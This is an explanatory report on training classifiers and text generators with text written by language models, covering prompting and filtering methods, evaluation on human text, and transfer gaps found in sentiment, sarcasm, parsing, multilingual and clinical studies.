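# Training classifiers and text generators on data written by language models: how well it transfers to real tasks and what limits it

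## How a language model writes a training set, and how the result is tested

A language model learns from a very large body of human text to predict the next word, and it writes by predicting one word after another. Researchers use this ability to make training data for other models. A language model can write thousands of film reviews, short stories or messages from patients to a clinic in minutes, and a second model can learn from them instead of from examples that people wrote. Such text is called synthetic data, and it costs very little. How well the second model then handles text written by people is uncertain and varies a good deal from task to task.

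The source model writes the training examples, and the student model learns from them. The student may be a classifier, which puts each text into one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a review. It may also be a text generator, which writes text such as a story, a summary or the next turn of a dialogue.

Classifying film reviews as positive or negative is a convenient example of the whole process. The usual human-written dataset contains 50,000 reviews from the film site IMDB, each labelled by sentiment, with half for training and half for testing. In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, write 3,000 positive and 3,000 negative reviews. They trained a small classifier on these and tested it on the human-written reviews.

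### Model-written text and model-made labels

A more modest way to save labour is to have a language model label text that people have already written. This report counts only model-written text as synthetic data. In *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?*, Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022) compared writing new text with labelling existing text, using sentences from film reviews. They trained the same small student model on training sets of 3,000 texts each. Accuracy is the share of human-written test sentences that the student classified correctly.

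| Training set | Cost (US$) | Time (minutes) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text, human labels | 221–300 | 1,000 | 88.47 |
| Human text, GPT-3 labels | 11.31 | 14 | 87.75 |
| GPT-3 text, written to a given label | 0.91 | 4 | 73.81 |

The student model scored less than one point lower when GPT-3 supplied the labels, and almost fifteen points lower when GPT-3 also wrote the text. GPT-3 is an old model and this is a single dataset, but the comparison shows that, on this task, GPT-3 could tell positive sentences from negative ones well and still wrote sentences that were worse training data than the human ones.

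Model-written text is useful partly because labelling requires existing human text and works poorly when there are many classes. Writing an example of a known class can then be easier than recognising the right class. Ding and colleagues also tried a task with 64 classes, each a relation between two named things in a sentence, such as a country and its head of government. The labelling prompt had room for only one example per relation, and the student scored below 1 out of 100 with all five prompt wordings they tried. For roughly the same money, GPT-3 wrote 12,800 sentences, each for a relation fixed beforehand, and the student trained on those scored 44.

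### Why people train on synthetic data

The most obvious reason to train on model-written data is cost. *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that labels from GPT-3 cost 50 to 96% less than labels from human annotators for the same student performance. In the table above, model-written text costs a small fraction of what those GPT-3 labels did. A small student model is also far cheaper to run than the large model that produced its training data.

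Privacy matters most in medicine. In their survey *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) point out that a hospital cannot publish what its patients write, but messages from invented patients can circulate freely. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote labelled medical sentences and a small local model learned from them to mark medical terms. The small model scored 64.0 on F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, while ChatGPT scored 23.4 when asked to mark the terms directly without examples. No real patient text left the premises, but Apartsin and Aperstein warn that synthetic notes as useful as real ones may carry the same privacy risk.

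Collecting enough real examples of a rare class, such as descriptions of a dangerous complication, may take years, while a source model can write as many as needed. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) cites earlier work by Møller and colleagues in which adding synthetic examples helped on rare classes, at the risk of passing on the source model's biases. Much the same reasoning applies to languages with little labelled text. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) produced training sets in eleven languages, including Welsh, Telugu and Swahili, from prompts containing ten human examples.

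Finally, the largest models already train on much of the available human text, and *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes real-world sources as gradually running out. This concern applies much more to pretraining new language models than to training a film-review classifier.

### From prompt to trained student

Later work follows the pattern set by two systems. In *ZeroGen* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a language model writes a labelled dataset without starting from any examples, and a much smaller student model learns from it. *Generating Training Data with Language Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduces SuperGen, which also filters the texts strictly before training.

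The central trick is to choose the label first and the text afterwards. In ZeroGen a program draws a label $y$ at random, with equal chances for every class, puts it into a prompt $T(y)$, and lets the source model $P$ continue:

$$y \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(y_1,\dots,y_k), \qquad x \sim P(\cdot \mid T(y)).$$

For a positive review, the prompt was "The movie review in positive sentiment is:" followed by an opening quotation mark. Whatever the model wrote before the closing mark became a training text labeled "positive". SuperGen used "Rating: 5.0" to prompt for positive reviews and "Rating: 1.0" for negative ones. The source models in these two systems could only continue a text, so the prompts were written as the start of one. Prompts for models trained to follow instructions are longer and more like a request to write a particular text.

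Li, Zhu and colleagues split their prompt into a context prompt and a data-generation prompt. In the context prompt, they told the source model to play a film critic with a distinctive style who posts strongly worded reviews on IMDB. In the data-generation prompt, they asked for one review and specified the film's genre, whether the verdict should be positive or negative, and the number of words. After each review, they asked, "Can you provide something more diverse compared to the previously generated data?" For short texts such as tweets, they made this request only after every tenth item, to save time.

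How the model picks each next word matters as much as asking it for variety. A language model gives every possible next word a score $s_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities proportional to $\exp(s_i/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. A temperature near zero makes the model take the most likely word every time, and a high one makes the choice almost random. Top-$k$ sampling, also common, limits the draw to the $k$ most likely words. Ye and colleagues measured the effect of such choices on synthetic IMDB reviews. When the source model always took the most likely word, 99.7% of the reviews carried the intended sentiment, according to a classifier trained on human data, but the reviews were nearly copies of one another. Their average overlap in short word sequences, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.92, against 0.30 for human reviews, and the student's accuracy was 74.4%. When the model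 drew from the 40 most likely words, the overlap fell to 0.25 and only 84.9% of the reviews fitted their label, but the student's accuracy rose to 83.7%. On film reviews, then, repetitive data harmed the student more than a fair number of wrong labels did. On a question-answering task, drawing from only the five most likely words worked better, so no single setting suits every task.

The methods so far use zero-shot generation, in which the prompt describes the task but contains no real examples. In few-shot generation, the prompt also shows the source model a few human-written texts with their labels. Li, Zhu and colleagues set aside a tenth of the human training set as a pool, drew fresh examples from it before each new text, and told the model to imitate them without merely rewording them. The student trains only on the synthetic texts, but few-shot generation still needs some human-written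 examples, though the number can be very small (Pecher and colleagues used ten).

Repeating a fixed prompt tends to produce the same few texts, and one way to reduce this repetition is to vary the prompt's contents. The genre and word count in the film prompt already provide some variation. Li, Bonatti and colleagues (2024), in *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification*, had a language model list 500 topics for each task and put a random one into every prompt. This usually gave the most varied data of the five methods they compared, while the fixed zero-shot prompt gave the least varied. Other prompts specify an imagined author, or persona. Apartsin and Aperstein describe generating messages from women recovering from a caesarean section with prompts that specify both the writer's profile and the medical urgency, at a temperature of 1.3. The discussion of remedies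 covers how much such attributes improve the student.

Near-copies still get through, so a filter has to remove them. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, whose tasks include film reviews on a five-step scale, use the Jaccard similarity of two texts, the number of elements they share divided by the number of distinct elements in both together. If the elements are single words, "A moving and beautifully acted film" and "A moving and beautifully shot film" share five out of seven, a similarity of 0.71. Lago and colleagues set the limit at 0.4 and use a fast approximation called MinHash instead of the exact calculation. They link every pair of texts above the limit and keep a subset in which no two texts are linked. They then discard any remaining text that is too close to the human dataset behind the prompts, because a source model may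 reproduce human texts it has seen, and a student that learns from such copies is not learning from synthetic data. Across their tasks, they often had to generate between 3 and 25 times as many texts as the human dataset held to end up with the same number.

Next come the labels. A prompt for a negative review does not guarantee a negative review, and *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning* (2022) showed why this matters: a student trained on ZeroGen data got rapidly worse after a few passes through the data, as it began to memorise the faulty examples. SuperGen deals with the problem by overproduction. It generates about ten times as many texts as it needs and ranks them by the average log-probability of their words, given the prompt,

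$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid \text{prompt},\, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

and keeps the top tenth. The average over the $n$ words stops short texts from winning merely by being short. During training SuperGen also drops any example whose label disagrees with the student's own predictions, averaged over the earlier steps of training. The ranking has an obvious price, since the most probable texts are likely to be the most conventional ones.

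More recent pipelines ask a language model whether each sample is acceptable. Pecher and colleagues give the source model the sample, the task description and a list of criteria, such as whether the text is wholly in the right language. They also check a portion by hand, and generate replacements until every class has 200 texts. Using the source model to check its own output is cheap, but Apartsin and Aperstein caution that a model with the same weaknesses as the generator may approve its errors. Several of the studies they describe use an independent model as judge for that reason.

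The student model is then trained in the ordinary way. In the film example, the student is BERT or RoBERTa, small language models that have learned general English from human text and turn a passage into a list of numbers. Li, Zhu and colleagues added a small untrained network that maps those numbers to "positive" or "negative", then adjusted the student on the labelled reviews, a step known as fine-tuning. They did this three times for each dataset and averaged the scores. Three runs may be too few, because Pecher and colleagues repeated each of their runs twenty times and found that students trained on synthetic data scored below chance noticeably more often than students trained on human data.

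Most of these steps also apply to training a text generator. Each training example is an instruction with its response, or a dialogue of several turns, instead of a text with a label, and the student learns to produce the response. Its output is harder to evaluate than a classifier's because a story, for example, has no single correct version to compare it with.

### Scoring the student on human text

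To test synthetic data for a classifier, researchers train the classifier only on that data and then measure how well it labels human-written texts whose correct labels are known. Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017) named this procedure "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real" in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*. They were working with medical data rather than text, and wanted to know whether artificial records of intensive-care patients were good enough to share in place of the real ones. In a trial on images of handwritten digits, a classifier trained on real images labelled 99.1% of the real test images correctly, and one trained on synthetic images labelled 97.5% correctly.

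Accuracy, the measure in that trial, misleads when one class is much larger than the others. Pecher and colleagues met this in a test of sarcasm detection, where a student could exceed 80% accuracy by giving every text the same label. The usual remedy is macro-F1. For each class, count the texts that the student rightly put there (true positives, $TP$), those it wrongly put there (false positives, $FP$) and those it missed (false negatives, $FN$). Then

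$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, however small a class may be.

Suppose that 15 of 100 texts are sarcastic. Student A labels every text as plain and is right 85 times. Student B finds 10 of the 15 sarcastic texts but also labels 10 plain texts as sarcastic, so it is also right 85 times. The two have the same accuracy, although A finds no sarcastic texts. A's F1 is 170/185, or 0.92, on the plain class and 0 on the sarcastic class, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.46. B's F1 scores are 150/165, or 0.91, and 20/35, or 0.57, so its macro-F1 is 0.74. On the IMDB reviews, which are half positive and half negative, accuracy and macro-F1 are almost the same.

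Neither number means much alone, because tasks differ in difficulty even for students with the best human data. The informative quantity is a difference. Write $S(a \to b)$ for the score of a student trained on data $a$ and tested on data $b$. Then

$$\text{transfer gap} = S(\text{real} \to \text{real}) - S(\text{synthetic} \to \text{real}),$$

with the same kind of student and the same human test set in both terms. For film reviews with RoBERTa as the student, Li, Zhu and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 89.0 after training on human reviews and 81.2 after training on zero-shot synthetic ones, a transfer gap of 7.8 points. Few-shot generation gave 82.4, which makes the gap 6.6 (the paper prints 1.6, evidently a slip). Film reviews are among the easier cases.

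The formula compares two kinds of data only if both training sets are the same size. Ye and colleagues reported that a small network of an older type scored 78.4% on film-review sentences when trained on synthetic text and 76.3% when trained on human text. But the synthetic set had 200,000 sentences and the human set fewer than 7,000, and Ye's team suspected that the difference in size explained the result. Li, Zhu and colleagues therefore cut the larger set to the size of the smaller before training.

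For somebody with a fixed budget, the right comparison is at equal cost rather than equal size, because synthetic text is so cheap. On the task with 64 relations, Ding and colleagues paid about 99 dollars for 12,800 sentences from GPT-3, this time with five examples per relation, and the student reached an F1 of 67.7. The same sum, or up to twice as much, bought only 704 human-labelled sentences, which gave an F1 of 34.2. With as many human-labelled sentences as synthetic ones, the score was 85.0, but the labelled data cost at least 1,800 dollars. The transfer gap assumes datasets of equal size, which is the right condition for finding out what is wrong with the synthetic text.

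Synthetic data held back for testing cannot reveal the gap between synthetic and real data, because the test set lacks the same kinds of text as the training set. Suppose a fifth of real reviews are ironic or ambivalent, and the source model never writes any like that. A student that gets 95% of the plain reviews right and half of the others will score 95% on the synthetic test and 86% on real reviews. Training on real data and testing on synthetic data has the same weakness. Hyland and colleagues observed that if the source model has collapsed into a few stock patterns, a student trained on real data will still recognise them, and the score will not drop. In their digit experiment, this reversed test gave 98.8%, closer to the real-data figure than the 97.5% from training on synthetic data and testing on real data.

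Even so, synthetic tests are common, especially in fields where human data is hard to get. Apartsin and Aperstein present thirteen clinical systems, nearly all trained and tested on synthetic messages, and name transfer to authentic messages as the central open question. Their case of women recovering from caesareans shows how little one can conclude from the scores. The best student model sorted the messages by urgency with a macro-F1 of 0.97. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the messages, reached 0.98 with no training on the task.

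## How well classifiers trained on synthetic text do on real text

The film-review scores above come from a 2023 experiment in which Li, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the source model for ten classification tasks, ranging from the topic of a news story to whether a short text is a joke. For each label, the model wrote 3,000 texts from zero-shot prompts and 3,000 from few-shot prompts. The table shows the macro-F1 of RoBERTa students on human-written test texts after training on each kind of data. The last column shows how well paid annotators agreed on the labels of a sample of the test texts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

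| Task | Human data | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (AG News) | 94.6 | 88.6 | 92.9 | 0.51 |
| Relation between two named things | 97.0 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 0.43 |
| Film-review sentiment (IMDB) | 89.0 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 0.19 |
| Spam in text messages | 97.3 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 0.27 |
| Emotion in Reddit comments | 91.3 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 0.30 |
| Irony in tweets | 74.0 | 57.8 | 83.3 | 0.03 |
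| Emotion in tweets | 75.8 | 64.6 | 66.3 | 0.17 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 91.8 | 54.3 | 61.5 | 0.01 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 85.0 | 58.5 | 75.0 | −0.03 |
| Humour | 96.7 | 54.9 | 84.0 | 0.06 |

Students trained on human data scored higher in nineteen of the twenty comparisons. Those trained on zero-shot data scored 17 points lower on average. For few-shot data the paper reports an average loss of 6.7 points, but that figure includes the misprint for film reviews, and the scores in the table give about 7.2. Neither average is typical, because the losses varied widely between tasks. Zero-shot students scored 4 to 8 points lower on the first four tasks but about 40 points lower on sarcasm and humour, where they did little better than guessing between two labels. BERT students showed much the same pattern, scoring 97.0 on humour after training on human data, 56.0 on zero-shot data and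 86.9 on few-shot data.

### Subjective tasks lose more

Li and colleagues suspected that subjectivity would matter, so they used crowd workers' judgments to rank the tasks by it. Each worker saw ten pairs of tasks, with descriptions, labels and examples, and chose the more objective task in each pair. "Objective" meant that clear features such as keywords determine the label, without personal interpretation. After excluding inattentive workers, the researchers had 540 choices from 54 people. For each pair, they recorded which task the workers on the whole found more subjective, then used a sorting algorithm to turn these results into a ranking. Tasks counted as tied if the results were circular, with A more subjective than B, B than C, and C than A.

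The workers rated news topics the most objective, then relations, with film reviews and spam tied for third. They rated the other six tasks more subjective. With RoBERTa as the classifier, the zero-shot gap averaged 5.8 points on the four objective tasks and 24.4 on the six subjective ones. Few-shot data reduced these averages to 3.6 and 9.5.

The same relation holds between texts within a task. For a text $i$ with $K_i$ annotators, let $r_i^k$ be the label that annotator $k$ chose. Agreement on the text is the share of annotators who chose its most popular label,

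$$a_i = \max_{y} \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i} \mathbb{1}(r_i^k = y),$$

so four votes out of five for "funny" give 0.8. Li and colleagues scored BERT students trained on zero-shot data only on texts whose agreement exceeded a threshold, and then raised the threshold step by step. On eight of the ten tasks, accuracy rose with it. Students trained on human data also did better on the clearer texts, but the effect was usually weaker. The two exceptions were sarcasm and financial news, where the synthetic-data students did badly on clear and unclear texts alike, perhaps because GPT-3.5-Turbo knew too little about politics and finance.

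Classifiers trained on synthetic text may do worse on subjective tasks partly because the text covers too little of the variety in human writing. Li and colleagues measured the distance between each text and its nearest neighbour in the same dataset. Human texts were generally the farthest apart and zero-shot texts the closest together, and the difference was significantly larger on the six subjective tasks. For example, the source model seems to have produced only some of the many forms of sarcasm that people use.

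Another difficulty is that the official labels often come from a majority vote among one group of annotators, and Li and colleagues point out that a source model may not be able to reproduce that group's view. In the humour task, annotators hardly agreed on which texts were funny, yet a student trained on the human dataset matched its official labels 97% of the time. The student could hardly have done that by judging humour alone, and it probably picked up regular differences in wording or format between the texts labelled as humorous and the rest. A source model given only a task description has no information about those differences. Consistent with this explanation, adding human examples to the prompt raised the humour score from 54.9 to 84.0. On sarcasm, though, human examples recovered only 7 of the 37 lost points.

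Irony in tweets is unusual because few-shot synthetic data beat human data by 9.3 points with both students. Li and colleagues suggest that language models are good at loose, creative writing such as ironic tweets. That cannot fully explain this result, because the RoBERTa student trained on zero-shot tweets from the same model scored 16.2 points below the one trained on human tweets. The human data for this task was also the least effective of the ten human datasets, which left more room for synthetic data to do better.

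### Newer source models on four tasks

GPT-3.5-Turbo is long out of date. In September 2026 Lago and colleagues published a comparison of six open models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion), Qwen 3 (8 billion), and three versions of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion). Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. All six models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

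Two of the four tasks are ordinary classification. In one, the student rates sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, and in the other it marks every emotion present in a tweet. The remaining two require a label for every word. Part-of-speech tagging marks words as nouns, verbs and so on. Dependency parsing links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation. In "The children built a sandcastle", for example, "children" depends on "built" as its subject.

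Each source model generated text using four prompts. The simplest, "naive", described the task and the usual length of a text. "Exemplified" added two human-written examples. "Difficulty-aware" showed two human-written texts each that were easy, hard and ambiguous for an earlier student model. "Ambiguous-targeted" showed the same texts but asked only for ambiguous ones. The student model was RoBERTa, and each synthetic dataset was as large as the corresponding human dataset.

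| Task | Human data | Four source models of 7–12 billion parameters, difficulty-aware prompt | Best synthetic result from any model and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-way sentiment | 58.1 | 38.3–43.0 | 44.1 |
| Emotions in tweets | 59.0 | 26.4–40.8 | 43.5 |
| Part-of-speech tags | 93.0 | 71.9–82.2 | 83.9 |
| Dependency parsing | 93.2 | 8.5–24.9 | 36.2 |

The sentiment and tagging scores are accuracies. The emotion score is the Jaccard similarity between the predicted and correct sets of emotions, and the parsing score is the share of words with both the right link and the right relation. Even the best synthetic data left gaps of 9 to 16 points on sentiment, tagging and emotion, and 57 points on parsing.

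Parsing results are so poor because a program cannot choose the labels in advance, the way it does for film reviews, so the source model must write each sentence and also produce a correct link for every word in it. Llama could not write even tagged sentences in a usable format, and only Qwen and the two larger Gemma models managed parses. Lago and colleagues had to repair the structure of about 28% of those parses to obtain valid trees. Bad labels therefore account for at least as much of the parsing gap as unnatural sentences do.

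Data for these tasks also took the most effort to generate. To get valid labels for tagging and parsing, Lago and colleagues had to sample more cautiously, which made the output more repetitive. This is one reason they had to generate much more text than they kept.

### How hard synthetic examples are to learn

A score on real text shows that something is missing from a synthetic dataset but gives little idea of what it is. Lago and colleagues looked for it with data maps, a technique that Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020 for human datasets. The method follows the student through training. At each of $T$ points in time, it records the probability $p_t(y \mid x)$ that the student gives to the intended label $y$ of a training text $x$. Three numbers then describe the text:

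$$\text{confidence:}\quad \gamma = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y \mid x)$$

$$\text{variability:}\quad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(p_t(y \mid x)-\gamma\bigr)^2}$$

$$\text{correctness:}\quad c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\bigl(y = \arg\max_{y'} p_t(y' \mid x)\bigr)$$

Suppose a student gives the correct one of two labels probabilities of 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 at four points in training. Its confidence is 0.5, its variability is about 0.16, and its correctness is 0.5, because the correct label had the higher probability at two of the four points. A text with high confidence and low variability counts as easy, one with low confidence and low variability as hard, and one with high variability as ambiguous. Ambiguous texts tend to lie near the boundary between classes, and a student can learn a good deal from them. The method averages the probabilities over labels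 when a text has several, and over words for tagging and parsing.

On the two classification tasks, most of the synthetic datasets were easier to learn than the human ones. On sentiment, the map of Gemma 27B's data was close to the human map, but the tweets it wrote for the emotion task included no hard examples. On parsing, the synthetic data was much harder to learn than the human data, and its map had no easy examples, while the human map had many. Labels full of errors would produce this result, because a student model cannot become confident about links that follow no rule.

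The type of prompt had no consistent effect on the maps. Even explicitly asking for ambiguous texts raised the variability for some models and tasks and lowered it for others. Lago and colleagues conclude that the differences come mainly from the source model.

Easy synthetic examples can also train a classifier less well than easy human ones. When Lago and colleagues kept only the third of the human sentiment data with the highest confidence, the student scored 56.5, compared with 58.1 on the full dataset. The same cut reduced the score from 38.3 to 19.9 with Gemma 12B's data and from 40.7 to 17.6 with Llama's, which is roughly the level of guessing among five labels. The score fell by 11.5 points with Qwen's data and 4.4 with Olmo's. The easiest synthetic reviews may be variations on a few stock phrases, while easy human reviews presumably still differ a good deal. The pattern is not general,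 since scores did not collapse in this way on the emotion data.

### Small training sets in eleven languages

Pecher and colleagues reported much better results for synthetic data in January 2026. They generated the text with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, a far larger model than the ones above. The tasks were to classify text by sentiment (positive or negative), topic (seven news-like topics) and intent (ten things a user might want from a voice assistant). The main classifier they trained was XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa.

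With up to about 100 training texts, synthetic and human data produced equally good classifiers. Beyond that, adding human data kept improving the classifiers, while adding synthetic data helped less and less. With 400 texts, the largest number compared, the gap was up to 5 points in English and German and up to 10 points in the other nine languages, for which less text is available. Pecher and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to the low diversity of the synthetic texts, but they had not prompted the source model for variety.

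With fewer than 100 texts, synthetic and human data train classifiers about equally well, which helps anybody who has almost no labelled data. This does not mean that the two kinds of text are equally informative, because a classifier trained on 100 human examples still performs far below what it could reach with more human data. The English sarcasm test has a similar limitation. Human data led by at most 4 points there, compared with the 30-point few-shot gap in the 2023 experiment on headlines. But scores barely moved as the number of human or synthetic examples grew, so the classifier trained on human data was a weak standard of comparison.

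Pecher and colleagues mainly tested whether a large model is more useful for writing training data or for classifying texts directly. On average, student models trained on its synthetic texts overtook it after about 50 texts, though in English and German a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa needed 100 to 150 to do so reliably. When trained on all the synthetic data, the fine-tuned students beat the large model by 13 points in the languages with the least text and by 5 to 6 points in English and German.

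These averages combine tasks with very different results. On intent recognition, students beat the source model by up to 40 points in the languages with the least text and by up to 30 in English and German. On sentiment, the fine-tuned student never overtook the source model, and in English and German it was about 5 points behind. Sentiment is a very common task with only two labels, and a large model already handles it well without training, whereas intent recognition has ten labels whose boundaries depend on the dataset.

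The comparison somewhat favoured the students, because the source model classified without the ten human examples that were in its generation prompts. Those examples show how a particular dataset separates one intent from another, so they may account for some of the students' advantage. A stricter test would have given the source model the same ten examples when it classified.

*Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale* reports a similar result in medicine. Llama 3.1 70B wrote questions and answers about clinical notes, and a student model with 8 billion parameters trained on them. The student answered test questions more accurately than Llama 3.1 70B. Those questions were also synthetic, although people had checked the answers by hand.

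### Clinical text

Medicine has the strongest reasons for using synthetic text, but the evidence that it works there is mixed. *Measuring the gap*, a 2026 study of software that removes patients' identities from clinical notes, reports that some earlier studies found synthetic notes similar enough to real ones to be useful, while others found that they miss features specific to particular institutions and tasks. Much of this disagreement may come from differences in how much real text goes into the synthetic notes.

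*Synthetic4Health* reports almost no gap between training on synthetic text and training on real text. Its method hides 30% of a real clinical letter, leaves the medical terms in place and has a language model fill the blanks. A model trained to find medical terms in these letters reached an F1 of 0.853, against 0.855 for one trained on the originals. But most of each letter is still the clinician's own wording, so this result shows little about training on text that a language model writes from scratch.

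*MediSim*, a system for simulating patient records, generated synthetic discharge notes from the diagnosis codes of real patients. Classifiers trained on the synthetic notes to predict the 25 most common codes from a note scored 0.520 on real notes, compared with 0.582 for classifiers trained on real notes.

Synthetic text works less well for training classifiers to assign rarer or more exact codes. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, used models to rephrase on the order of a million real hospital notes. The rephrased notes remained useful for coarse predictions but lost details that a classifier needs to assign International Classification of Diseases codes. Rephrasing a note in pieces preserved much more detail but made the notes less accurate, because the model no longer saw the whole context.

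Classifiers can score much lower on real text than on synthetic text when the model that wrote their training data had no real notes to work from. In *Context-Aware Sentence Classification of Radiology Reports Using Synthetic Data*, Kikuchi, Yamagishi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write 3,104 Japanese radiology reports and a smaller OpenAI model to label each sentence as background, a positive finding, a negative finding or a continuation of the previous sentence. Classifiers trained on this data labelled 94 to 95% of sentences correctly in synthetic reports, but 78 to 81% in real reports from seven hospitals.

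Kikuchi and colleagues stress that precision on positive findings held up. When their best student marked a sentence as reporting an abnormality, it was right 95.7% of the time on synthetic reports and 95.2% on real ones. But the students' recall was lower on real reports, where they found only 70 to 73% of the positive findings, compared with 90 to 96% in synthetic ones. The published figures also imply that the best student mistook other sentences for positive findings at no less than twice the rate on real reports. Precision stayed steady despite this because positive findings made up 43% of the sentences in the real reports, compared with 20% in the synthetic test set.

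The choice of which model to train on synthetic text can make a large difference to how well it does on real text. *Large Language Model–Generated Synthetic Data for Parole and Probation Detection* (Mitra, Druhl and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to identify patients on parole or probation from US Department of Veterans Affairs clinical notes. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 10,000 short examples, of which 7,579 remained after near-copies and examples on which a second model disagreed were removed. The table gives macro-F1 for several systems on synthetic examples and on 293 real notes.

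| System | Synthetic test | Real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the words "parole" and "probation" | 50.6 | 76.5 |
| The same search, ignoring negated mentions | 60.7 | 77.6 |
| Logistic regression, trained on synthetic data | 89.9 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on synthetic data | – | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted without examples | 78.3 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted with synthetic examples | 90.3 | 87.0 |

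Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, scored 34 points lower on the real notes than on the synthetic test, and did much worse on the notes than a plain keyword search. The synthetic examples averaged 15 words and were nearly always one sentence long, while the real notes averaged 729 words. Mitra and colleagues cut the notes into three-sentence passages to reduce this mismatch, but the passages were still about four times as long as the training examples. A quarter of the synthetic examples were also negated ("not on probation"), while the real test set had no negated examples.

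The 8-billion-parameter Llama student did much better, but it beat keyword search by only about 4 points, and its lead over the untrained 70-billion-parameter model was not statistically significant. The synthetic data helped most when it was used as examples in the larger model's prompt, without any training.

Neither Mitra and colleagues nor Kikuchi and colleagues report results for a student model trained on real notes, so the drops in score they report combine the weakness of the synthetic training data with the greater difficulty of the real test. The thirteen systems that Apartsin and Aperstein present do not help separate these effects, because the only one with a reported score on real messages, a classifier of patients' questions about medication, was trained on both real and synthetic questions.

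### What makes the gap larger or smaller

These studies differ in so many ways that comparing one paper's gap with another's is of limited use. Comparisons within a study are safer, and they suggest that the task matters most. In the 2023 study, the zero-shot gap ranged from 4 points on spam to 42 on humour, with the same source model and kind of student model.

Some of that variation depends on the dataset. Human training and test texts usually come from the same collection, so a student trained on human data gains an advantage by learning the collection's peculiarities. Lago and colleagues make it possible to estimate this advantage by also testing their sentiment students on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Averaged over all 24 combinations of source model and prompt, the gap between training on human and synthetic reviews was 19.8 points on film reviews and 12.7 on Yelp.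 The student trained on human film reviews scored one point lower on Yelp, while those trained on synthetic reviews scored six points higher. On a second set of texts, the smallest gap also narrowed from 9.1 to 5.6 points in tagging and from 57.0 to 52.8 in parsing. A developer whose real texts differ from any existing dataset may therefore lose less by using synthetic data than the usual tests suggest.

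The size of the human training set matters mainly when the set is tiny. On all four tasks tested by Lago and colleagues, classifiers trained on a random third of the human data scored higher than those trained on any complete synthetic dataset. On sentiment, the scores were 54.2 with human data and 44.1 with synthetic data, and on emotions they were 58.9 and 43.5. The human data would have to be cut much further to reach the range in which Pecher and colleagues found the two kinds of data equal.

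The evidence on whether the gap depends on language is mixed. In the multilingual study, the gap was up to twice as large in languages other than English and German, but the sentiment datasets also differed in subject, with German texts about transport and Romanian ones mostly about products. Lago and colleagues repeated their experiments in Spanish and French, two languages with plenty of text, and found results similar to those in English. The smallest tagging gap was 5.6 points in Spanish, 8.9 in French and 9.1 in English, and the smallest gap on emotions was 17.6 points in Spanish and 15.5 in English.

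The three sizes of Gemma 3 offer the cleanest comparison of source models because they belong to one family. The table shows each model's English scores, averaged over the four prompts.

| Source of training data | Sentiment | Emotions | Tags | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 36.5 | 36.4 | 71.9 | no valid output |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 37.7 | 38.0 | 81.2 | 20.7 |
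| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 36.0 | 42.6 | 83.8 | 30.6 |
| Human | 58.1 | 59.0 | 93.0 | 93.2 |

Larger models clearly wrote better data for tagging and parsing, where correct labels are hard to produce. The improvement was smaller on emotions, and there was hardly any on sentiment, where the averages were 39.1, 40.1 and 41.6 after excluding one unusually bad run per model. A more capable source model makes fewer labelling mistakes, but these figures are little evidence that its film reviews are also much more like real ones. The prompt also mattered for parsing, although its effect on the data maps was inconsistent. Including two human examples in the prompt raised the parsing score with Gemma 27B's data from 14.6 to 36.2.

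The newest source model in these studies, GPT-5.2, predates 2026. It wrote the synthetic notes in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, which are based on 63,142 private notes that social workers at a US housing agency wrote after meeting clients. A local model extracted facts from the real notes, and a program used those facts to estimate how often needs, services and setbacks occur and follow one another. The program then generated fictional client histories, and GPT-5.2 turned them into prose, using a few redacted real notes as style examples.

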